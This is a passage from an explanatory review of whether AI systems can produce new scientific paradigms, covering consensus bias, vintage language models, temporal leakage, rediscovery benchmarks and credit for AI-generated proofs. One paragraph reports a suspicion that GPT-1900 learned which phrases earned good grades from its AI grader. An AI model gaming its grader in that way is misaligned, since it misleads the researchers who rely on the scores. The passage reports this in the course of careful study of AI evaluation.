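| Reports in prose, biology favours the rival | 27% | 65% |

The figures are the share of 48 cases in which each model found the best-supported solution. The drop from neutral to unfavourable biology is large for Claude, but for GPT-5.6 Sol it could be chance. When the researchers asked Claude to formalise the evidence, it succeeded in 44% of the unfavourable cases, and in 92% when they also told it that two laboratories had run each experiment. So Claude had a strong default towards the expected answer, but one added sentence could mostly remove it. Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the constraints was the more scientific choice. The best-supported solution led its rival by one constraint, so someone who trusted the biology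 could reasonably have chosen the rival.

Models sometimes abandon a famous law. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, gave a Claude agent data from simulated worlds with altered physics and neutral variable names. In one, gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^2.3 instead of 1/r². The agent recovered the altered law in four of five runs, and in one of them it rejected the familiar law because the orbit slowly rotated, as Mercury's does.

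The model did worse with a drag force that grew as speed to the power 1.6, recovering the law in one of five runs. In one failure, its own fit gave a power of about 1.54, but it reported ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, and two of those 23 used unaltered laws, so the results can't show whether familiarity caused the errors.

Part of the problem is that language models neglect evidence more generally. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents at work in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of the records, and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. The models tested are now old. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also labelled the records.

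Models can even lag behind a consensus that has changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions whose accepted answers had changed, and the models did better on the older answers. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues gave 14 models the updated guidelines. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully adopted it in 58.5%. Even the strongest model had a gap of 20 percentage points between recognising and fully adopting revisions.

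### When one heresy in a hundred is right

Past cases where the consensus was wrong would make a better test. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart. Geologists took about 40 years to accept this, according to Physics Today's *Continental drift* (2016), because he had no mechanism to explain the motion. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren met similar resistance when they blamed a bacterium for stomach ulcers, which doctors attributed to acid and stress.

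Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model would have sided with these dissenters given the evidence available at the time. Current models were trained on text that reveals how both cases turned out. Training a model only on older text would avoid this problem, but the model would also learn the prejudices of that period.

Wegener's critics had some reason to doubt him. Scientific American points out that his hypothesis was wrong in many respects, since whole plates of the crust move rather than single continents, and he had the driving force wrong. Most heresies are completely wrong. Suppose that one in a hundred is right. A model that always sides with the consensus would then be right 99% of the time but never find a new paradigm. A model that backs every heresy would find every new paradigm but be wrong 99% of the time. The table shows what happens with 10,000 heresies,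 of which 100 are true.

| Model's behaviour | True heresies backed | False heresies backed | Share of backed heresies that are true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backs every heresy | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Backs 80% of true ones and 20% of false ones | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Backs 80% of true ones and 5% of false ones | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Backs 80% of true ones and 0.8% of false ones | 80 | 79 | 50% |

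A useful dissenter has to reject false heresies very reliably. If one heresy in 100 is true, the odds start at 1 to 99, and by Bayes' rule, reaching even odds takes evidence that is 99 times as likely if the heresy is true as if it is false. Three independent tests would be enough if each result were five times as likely under a true heresy as under a false one, since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. The choice of tests therefore matters more than boldness.

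*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models tell true biological hypotheses from false ones. The models saw the results of related experiments and rated how likely a hypothesis was to be true, for example that a certain drug lowers a gene's activity in a certain cancer cell line. Claude Opus 5 rated a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% of the time. If its ratings of true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that accepts 5% of the false ones would accept about a quarter of the true ones. If one in a hundred dissenting hypotheses were true, about 1 in 21 of those it accepted at that cut-off would be true.

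That is about five times better than choosing blindly, and it would be useful wherever a test is cheap. But these hypotheses were ordinary, and half were true by design, so real claims that contradict the consensus are probably harder to judge.

Igoe and colleagues then trained an open model to state accurate probabilities. The experiments it chose yielded about 2.5 times as much information each as the best frontier model's. Another version, trained without one of three fields, still gave sensible probabilities in that field but lost much of its ability to rank the hypotheses. That ability would matter most in unfamiliar territory, such as a new paradigm.

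### Whether science is narrowing

If many scientists rely on tools that favor consensus, the effect might show up in the literature. Djajadikerta cites a 2026 Nature study in which Hao and three colleagues analyzed 41 million papers. It found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers a range of topics about 5% narrower, apparently because AI draws researchers to problems with plenty of existing data. That would narrow science even if the models readily departed from consensus.

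Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, found little sign that research topics have narrowed across science as a whole. They analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and estimated topic diversity in each year by measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers differed. Diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began long before language models became popular in late 2022, and it has slowed slightly since 2021. In the health and life sciences it seemed to drop after 2022, but most of the drop disappeared when they removed 105 stock phrases found in licence notices, disclosures and similar passages.

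The two results are compatible, because Hao's group compared research that uses AI with research that doesn't, while Bekkerman's looked for a break in the whole literature. If a tenth of all papers used AI, only one random pair in a hundred would consist of two such papers. Even if those pairs became 5% more alike, the average difference between papers would fall by only 0.05%. Hao's group also counted AI tools in general, many of them older than chatbots. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the long narrowing of computer science partly to the field's concentration on deep learning as a subject, which began too early for language models to have caused it.

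Bao and colleagues' findings bear more directly on dissent. Among 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science, the share with no null claim in the abstract had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 but rose sharply afterward. The count used only abstracts, so stock phrases at the end of papers can't explain the rise. The timing suggests that language models may have contributed, but the comparison doesn't separate authors who used them from those who didn't.

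## Tests that stop a model's knowledge before a discovery

A model trained only on text from before a discovery can't have learned the answer from its training data. Asking it to make the discovery is therefore the most direct test of premise 1, that AI systems only recombine what their training data contain. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis suggested a version of this test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could reach general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

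Hassabis treats this as a test of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October he said he expected such a system within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, describes a different version of the test, in which the system's knowledge stops at 1901, the targets are Einstein's 1905 papers, and the system gets no hints.

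The cutoff date changes what the test measures. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, proposed that acceleration and gravity are equivalent, and predicted that gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would already have the idea that Zahavy thinks language models cannot reach. It would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein four more years and several wrong turns. The 1901 version is a better test of whether a machine can change a field's basic concepts.

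Both tests require training a new model on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompts telling a current model to pretend it is an earlier year, such as 1901, do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

### The Einstein Test as a protocol

In May 2026 five researchers set out a fuller procedure, which they also called the Einstein Test, in the magazine Communications of the ACM. It has four steps:

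1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen and supplies a dataset of what people knew before it. The system may train on these data and consult them during the test.
3. The testing team describes the problems that scientists of the time faced, without pointing to the details that turned out to matter.
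4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for an experiment that people could have done at the time, the team supplies the result. If the technique did not exist, the system may propose its own approach, and the team has to see that someone carries it out.

The test ends when the system says it has finished, states a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The five researchers also propose a prospective version, in which a system that has passed receives everything known today and must produce new breakthroughs in a chosen field.

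The fourth step improves on Hassabis's version because a system that can request measurements could ask what was in the water that William Farr's cholera victims drank. But two details would let a system pass without changing any concept. Lorentz's theory used the same equations as special relativity while treating the moving observer's time as a fiction, so a system that reproduced it would have a theory formally equivalent to Einstein's. The protocol also suggests guiding the system by asking it to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Hardly any physicist in 1904 thought that moving clocks really run slow, so this question would give the system the answer.

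### Models that stop in 1900, 1913 and 1930

Nobody seems to have run the full protocol, but several groups have built vintage language models. The table compares three of these models with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. The test results come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Easy school science questions | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
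| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | not reported | 77.4% | not tested | not tested |

The science questions are multiple choice, and guessing would get about 25% right. The recall figures are for versions of the models that their builders had trained to follow instructions. An answer counted as recall if it added correct information about the event, even if the year was wrong.

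Michael Hla built GPT-1900, as part of a project called Machina Mirabilis, to see whether a model with no knowledge of twentieth-century physics could reach any of it. Hla described observations that had puzzled physicists and the assumptions they put in doubt, then asked the model for an explanation. It partly succeeded on two topics. In some answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, it described light as coming in definite amounts of energy, which is close to what Einstein proposed in 1905. In some answers about Einstein's elevator thought experiment, it suggested that gravity and acceleration are equivalent.

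Hla was cautious about these results. Another language model had graded the answers, and Hla suspected that GPT-1900 had partly learned which kinds of phrases earned good grades. Hla also thought GPT-1900 was too small to reason properly and had at most glimpses of the right intuition.

The photoelectric result is weaker than it first looks. The most telling observation, that brighter light frees more electrons but not faster ones, dates from 1902, so a model whose knowledge stops at 1900 can get it only from the prompt. Newton had also argued that light consists of particles, so books available in 1900 already contained half of the answer. Einstein's new idea was that the energy of each unit depends on the light's frequency. The elevator prompt reveals even more of the answer, because thinking of the elevator was a large part of Einstein's contribution.

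Talkie is the largest of the three. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Its cutoff is too late to test it on relativity, but they suggest testing it on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's theoretical computing machine of 1936 and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying.

So far they have reported a more modest experiment, in which they gave talkie and other vintage models a standard test of programming in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after the cutoff. Each prompt included a few Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models did far worse than modern models of the same design, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to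 one of the examples.

In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but one changed character in 100 attempts is weak evidence. The Python test shows that a model can learn a little of a notation that was missing from its training data if someone supplies examples.

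### Why failures say little

A model that gets only 37% to 56% of easy school science questions right would be very unlikely to discover relativity, even if language models could in principle do so. Its failure is therefore hardly evidence of a limit. Vintage models also do worse than modern ones partly because their training text is of lower quality. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on old pages read by conventional scanning software gets only 30% of the benefit of training on the same pages typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to 70%.

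Vintage models, which are trained only on historical text, also seem to be worst at writing their own answers, the ability a discovery test depends on most. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language settings between 1831 and 1930. Vintage models did best when the measure was how probable they found the right answer, but commercial models did much better when the models had to write their own answers.

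Bigger models would help, but progress has been slower than planned. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and hoped to release it that summer. In September *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest historical models. The fixed supply of old text also limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of text from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Less text survives from before 1905. To reason as well as late-2026 systems, a vintage model would probably also need a great deal of further training on problems, all of it free of modern knowledge.

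### How later knowledge gets in

Information from after the cutoff can still reach a model, a problem called temporal leakage. An archive may record the wrong date for a document, or an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. Modern text-recognition programs can insert present-day facts into transcriptions of old pages, so talkie's builders avoided them.

Talkie's filters missed some text from after its cutoff date. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and listed several of his laws. It also had some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". That may be fair for modern test questions, but it is too strong for historical facts.

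Modern influence can also enter when a model is trained to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues took their example questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to grade talkie's responses and to chat with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists.

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial notes from their corpus. In the conversational training, every response could use only words from a particular passage written before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude wrote some of the instructions for those responses, and people checked them.

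Some later knowledge still got into the training data. TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to an error in the dates of periodicals. The library's date for a journal can be the year the series began, so later volumes of any journal founded before 1913 could pass the filter. This is a particular problem for a test about physics, because physicists publish in long-running journals.

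The usual check for leakage is to measure how much later events surprise a model. If the model gives a text of n bytes the probability p, its surprise is

−log₂(p) / n

bits per byte. A description of 100 bytes at 1 bit per byte has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. At 1.2 bits per byte it is about a million times less probable. Levine and colleagues measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 historical events from the New York Times. It rose after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for three vintage models, while a modern one stayed roughly flat.

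The cutoffs are broadly real, but an average over thousands of events cannot detect a few leaked pages. The low recall of later events in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the models fail to recall most of what they were certainly trained on. TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.6% of events from after it. If it recalls leaked events about as well as earlier ones, around 3% of the later events are in its training data. The same calculation gives 1.7% for talkie. Both estimates are rough, since some of the later "recall" may be guesswork.

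Even a tiny leak of later text could affect a test on relativity, because the theory's main idea fits in a paragraph. If 0.01% of talkie's training text were misdated, that would be 26 million tokens, or about 260 books.

### One prompt, line by line

The prompt can leak as much about a later discovery as the training data can. Here is a made-up prompt for special relativity, meant for a model whose knowledge stops at 1900 and written in the style of prompts that list observations and doubtful assumptions.

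| Line of the prompt | What it gives away |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments have found no sign of the earth's motion through the ether. | That this result matters more than the many other puzzles of 1900 |
| Maxwell's equations give light a single speed. | That the other half of the problem is in the theory of electricity |
| In mechanics, the speed of light should depend on the speed of the observer. | The contradiction itself |
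| Suppose that the experiments and Maxwell's equations are both right for every observer in uniform motion. | Einstein's two principles, and the rejection of Lorentz's approach |
| Which assumption about time must we then give up? | That the fault lies in the idea of time |

Each line is accurate, and someone could defend most of them as background. But together they leave little to do except algebra. Imagine a clock in which light bounces between two mirrors a distance L apart. For someone moving with the clock, a round trip takes 2L/c. For someone who sees the clock move sideways at speed v, the light follows a slanted path. If the round trip takes time t, Pythagoras's theorem gives

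(ct)² = (2L)² + (vt)²,

so t = (2L/c) / √(1 − v²/c²). The moving clock runs slow. A good school student could do this after reading the last two lines of the prompt, and a model that did it would have shown skill at deduction.

The prompt would be a much better test if testers removed its lines one at a time. With only the first three, a model could reasonably answer as Lorentz did, that moving objects shrink. With none of them, it would have to notice the conflict in the literature. Testers could then report how many lines a model needed instead of a pass or fail. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) uses a similar method for modern neuroscience. When an agent proposes a step that doesn't fit the study, the program releases up to four hints, each closer to the intended answer than the last.

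Hindsight also affects the choice of documents. A committee that assembles "everything known before 1905" will surely include Lorentz and Poincaré, but may skip the mechanical models of the ether that many physicists then took just as seriously. Using a whole library avoids that selection but introduces others. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from Harvard's book collections, which contain what librarians thought worth keeping. Both TypewriterLM and talkie learned almost entirely from English text, although much of the physics that led to relativity was written in German or French. Missing text could make a model's task harder or easier, so hindsight does not always help the model.

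### Using recent papers

Other researchers avoid training a new model. They take a modern one and test it on papers whose answers it should not have seen.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, as problem statements with the solutions removed. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them after criticism, without searching the literature. A language model judged that their solutions solved over 70% of the problems but matched the published solution in fewer than 19%. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were working out solutions instead of remembering them. They also report that the models failed when a solution required a method from a distant field.

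The success rate is probably too generous. The model that judged the proposals was also one of the models tested, and nobody carried the proposals out. Twenty experts compared solutions without knowing their origin and, when they had a preference, chose the models' over the published ones 73.5% of the time. But they were comparing written plans, and models' research ideas have previously lost their advantage once people tried them. The problem statements also came from papers that had already succeeded, so the models were given only problems already known to be solvable and worth solving.

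Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, went further and let agents run experiments. In their environment, Station, six agents choose their own lines of research, publish papers for one another and build on the results. Du and Chung gave them the main question and experimental setup from each of three ICLR papers, but no internet access. They had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

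| Question | Station | OpenAI's Codex agents | AI Scientist-v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a game-playing network make internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |

The 75.8% may be inflated. The paper on planning appeared at the 2025 conference, and the agents ran on models from 2026, which may well have seen it in training. Chung also co-wrote the paper, and someone who prepares an experimental setup knowing the answer can easily make the right experiment obvious. But memorization can't fully explain the result, because the rival systems used some of the same models and recovered much less.

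Du and Chung's additional tasks had no target paper and are cleaner tests. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait, such as a liking for cats, by training on number sequences that another model produced. The agents found that the effect grows and then shrinks as training is allowed to make a larger update to the model. Other researchers reported the same result in a paper published after the agents' knowledge cutoff. However, the instructions had suggested looking at how the effect depends on training settings, which narrows the search considerably.

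The agents' misses in the three rediscovery tasks are more relevant to new paradigms. They tended to miss findings that required building an explanation on top of earlier results. The agents were also free to pose their own questions, but when one of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond its findings, 75% scored 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they dwelt on minor details.

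Comparing a model's performance on papers from before and after its training cutoff shows how much memory contributes. Cui had agents work through the logic of 30 neuroscience papers, proposing studies and drawing conclusions from the results. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers published after their cutoffs. Cui suggests that models interpolate within what they know and fail to extrapolate. The drop suggests that memory inflated the scores on the older papers. It is weaker evidence that models can't extrapolate, because the sample is small, the cutoffs are uncertain, the models date from 2025, and the newer papers may have been harder.

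### What a clean pass would establish

If a vintage model did produce special relativity, leakage would be the obvious explanation to check. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model of that size had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the discovery and a 1 in 100 chance of having absorbed the answer from a misdated page. A pass would then be about ten times as likely to come from the leak. This is why a pass would need a published corpus that other people could search, and a repeat by another group with separately collected text. It would also matter how many attempts the model had made and who had picked out the good one.

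If a model passed, the result held up under those checks, and the prompt had left the model to find the conflict itself, this would refute premise 1 in its strong sense, because the model would have changed a basic concept of physics that all of its training text took for granted. It would also undermine Zahavy's claim that such a jump needs experience of the physical world. Since vintage models are weak, one success would suggest that much stronger systems could do the same more often.

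If a model trained only on text from before 1905 derived special relativity, that would not show that a machine can make discoveries before people do. Lorentz and Poincaré already had most of the equations by 1905, so the theory was probably within reach of several physicists. The tester also knows which question to ask because somebody has already answered it. A model might produce a hundred equally bold theories about other puzzles, all of them wrong, and a test limited to relativity would not reveal this.

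A fair test should therefore include puzzles for which the old theory was right, such as the irregular motion of Uranus, which Neptune explained. A model that explained every anomaly with a new theory of gravity would get Mercury right and Uranus wrong. Talkie's cutoff suits another such case. In 1930, energy seemed to disappear when certain atoms decayed, and Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not always conserved. That December, Wolfgang Pauli correctly suggested in a private letter that an unseen particle was carrying the missing energy away.

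## Recognising and crediting a paradigm produced with AI

The neutrino has no single discoverer. Pauli proposed it in 1930, Enrico Fermi built a theory of radioactive decay around it a few years later, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956. If a machine had taken one of these three steps, people would probably still be arguing about whether the machine had discovered the neutrino. A new paradigm would be even harder to credit, because it exists only once a community adopts it.

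### Who discovered oxygen

Kuhn used the discovery of oxygen to argue that the question "who discovered it, and when?" often has no answer. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele seems to have been the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas released by heated red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Antoine Lavoisier at first described it as air in a purer form, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere.

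For Kuhn, discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. Priestley had the gas but misidentified it. Lavoisier came much closer, but he also believed that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity" and became a gas only by combining with a substance of heat. Chemists gave up the principle of acidity after 1810 and the substance of heat in the 1860s, long after oxygen had become a standard substance. Kuhn would date the discovery only to between 1774 and about 1777.

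Machines now often produce results before anyone understands them. Krenn's program found a design that produced a ten-dimensional quantum state, and physicists took days to work out why it did. Volunteers confirmed within a day that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians are still working out what the argument is.

### A ledger for one result

One can record who posed the problem, proposed the idea, saw its importance, checked it and persuaded others, instead of naming a discoverer. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a good case for trying this, because people outside OpenAI wrote down what they checked and where the ideas came from. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a short version of the proof that they verified, followed by individual reflections.

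| Part of the work | Who did it | State of the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posed the problem | Paul Erdős, in 1946 | Undisputed |
| Proposed the idea | OpenAI's model | Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to three earlier groups of mathematicians, "at least in retrospect" |
| Saw its importance | Mathematicians, for the problem; nobody yet, for the method | Too early to say |
| Checked it | Nine mathematicians | They published the version they verified |
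| Persuaded others | Mostly the same nine | One of them, Noga Alon, had helped prove a result that made the conjecture look true |

The model fills one row of five, but sceptics said a machine could not fill that row. It didn't need to judge what was important, since Erdős had done that 80 years earlier. For a paradigm-level contribution, that judgement is much of the work. A system would make a convincing case if it filled the first three rows and records showed that nobody had steered it there. People could do the checking and persuading without weakening the claim, as Kepler and Galileo did for Copernicus.

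A record of who contributed what leaves out the resources each person had. A number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, calls Levent Alpöge perhaps the most adept person at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this is due to skill and how much to having access to better models and more computing power.

People may also disagree about where an idea came from. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted it after hearing about his and Alpöge's progress with it, which OpenAI denied. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the prompts and their dates.

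### Whose name goes on the paper

David Holmes of Leiden University told Quanta Magazine that people used to assume a paper's author had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for errors and could answer questions about the work. He thinks a language model can't do all of this. Leading journals had ruled in 2023 that an AI program can't be an author, mainly because it can't take responsibility.

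The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which Holmes helped write, is the closest thing mathematicians have to a common position. In it, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to search actively for the human sources of a result, and to keep credit and responsibility with people. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and over 3,000 people had signed it by late July.

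The Fields Medalist Tim Gowers attended the workshop that led to the Leiden Declaration but did not sign it. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he asks what human authorship would mean for the unit distance result, since nobody has credited the solution to a person and he thinks nobody should. He expects the ownership of theorems to matter less in future. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem in a single attempt and another makes the solution understandable, he thinks the second person should get most of the credit. Chemists came to divide the credit between Priestley and Lavoisier in roughly this way.

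AI companies credit mathematical results differently. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI has signed its results since May as a company, with no human authors, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett's *What does generative AI mean for science?* describes another arrangement in physics, a February 2026 paper by four theorists and OpenAI's Kevin Weil, who signed "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2.

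A statement of who did what matters more than a byline. In August, Claude raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said that Claude had also written a formal proof, two staff mathematicians had validated the paper, and two outside experts had examined it at short notice. Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, requires such statements. A person must take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it the contributor understands.

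### The Riemann prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. A solution must be published in an approved outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Even if a journal had published Alpöge's proof at once, the institute could not consider it before late 2028. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture is the only one to have won, and it took about eight years to do so.

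The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, accepts that the proof has passed formal verification but says the rules also require "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said it has not decided who should get the credit and will not award the money until mathematicians have extracted enough from the proof that people can understand, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026). Alpöge has not said whether he will claim the prize. OpenAI does not plan to take the Navier–Stokes prize.

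This seems a sensible standard for a prize, and it is close to Kuhn's, since it requires recognising both that something is and what it is. But it could give whoever explains the proof a stronger claim than whoever found it.

### Results that arrive faster than people can read them

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups on October 6, 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI described 63% of the groups as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Only 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal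 for difficult mathematics.

That leaves about 216 results without a complete formal proof. If each took two weeks to check, one expert would need more than eight years to check them all. The model spent about three hours on each. Mathematicians could probably check one such release, but not one every month.

Celik and Al-Hashimi, in *The Socratic PAUSE*, call the checking still to be done "verification debt". It grows when researchers build on results that nobody has examined. For example, if each result has a 1% chance of being wrong, an argument that depends on 20 of them has about an 18% chance of containing an error.

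Formal proofs can clear much of this debt, but they don't provide understanding. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the Riemann proof is probably longer than all the Lean code people had ever written. Another case is Claude's argument that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", meaning that one can describe it consistently with complex numbers. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the nearly 100-page paper was very poorly written.

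AI can also help with the explaining. Rubinstein used AI to write an unfinished guide to the Riemann proof, which grew by about 100 pages in a day, but the guide is one more long document to read. Gowers doubts that explaining will remain a human speciality. He mainly fears that people will stop putting in the years it takes to become experts, leaving a vast literature that no community understands. In Kuhn's terms, a new idea in such a literature could not become a paradigm, however good it was.

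### Measuring whether a field has changed

Citation counts show how much attention a paper gets, but not whether it changed anyone's approach. The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017, is a better attempt. It is based on the idea that a disruptive work makes its own sources unnecessary, so that later authors cite it without them:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

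Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite only the new work, nⱼ the number that cite both the new work and at least one of its sources, and nₖ the number that cite only the sources. If these are 10, 3 and 2, D = (10 − 3)/(10 + 3 + 2) = 0.47. The score runs from −1, if all these papers cite both the work and its sources, to 1, if none of them cite the sources.

In 2023 Park, Leahey and Funk reported a disruption score of 0.62 for Watson and Crick's paper on DNA, based on citations in its first five years. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which became the basis of most modern calculations of how electrons behave in materials, scored −0.22 because physicists kept citing the earlier theorem it relied on. So a paper can transform a field and still be classed as consolidating it.

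The score also depends heavily on a paper's reference list. If the new work in the example had also cited a popular paper that 85 otherwise unrelated papers cite, D would fall from 0.47 to 7/100 = 0.07. A paper with no references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that missing reference lists in the databases explained much of the decline in disruptiveness that Park's group had found across science.

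This is a particular problem for work by AI because, as Alper and colleagues complain, models often fail to cite the human work they draw on. If an AI had written the paper in the example and left out all its sources, the paper would get a perfect score from the 13 papers that cite it. AI systems can also write the citing papers, and many citations produced quickly by one model do not show that a field has changed.

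Such measures are not yet much use for judging work from 2026, because a five-year score for a paper published this year will not exist until 2031. The transformer took one to three years to become more than a translation program, and geologists took about half a century to accept that continents move. If an AI result this autumn began a new paradigm, it might look like any other unread preprint.

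### Setting the terms in advance

Researchers could avoid much of the argument about credit by fixing the system, the permitted human help, the number of attempts and the judges before a test begins. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King calls for rigorous evaluation and a complete record of where each result came from. In a test set up in advance like this, the answer can't leak to the system, as it could in a test on a past discovery, because nobody knows it yet.

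Successes alone are misleading without the number of attempts. OpenAI said that it gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are about 9% of them, and the full solutions about 6%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't judge the human contribution to the rest.

Anthropic's account of how Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is a better model for assigning credit. It says that over eleven days people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities. Those comments hardly matter for a known theorem, but in a search for a new paradigm, a comment on priorities could be the most important contribution.

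For the same reason, it would be better to fix only the field and the materials in advance, not the question. No physicist in 1900 would have registered "what do moving clocks show?" as the problem to solve. It would also be better to log everything and let outside experts judge later what the system chose to work on.

The best-known goal is Hiroaki Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to build AI systems by 2050 that can make Nobel-quality discoveries largely on their own. King thinks progress is ahead of schedule. Meeting the challenge would not show that a machine had produced a paradigm, because scientific revolutions are, by Dyson's count, far rarer than Nobel prizes.

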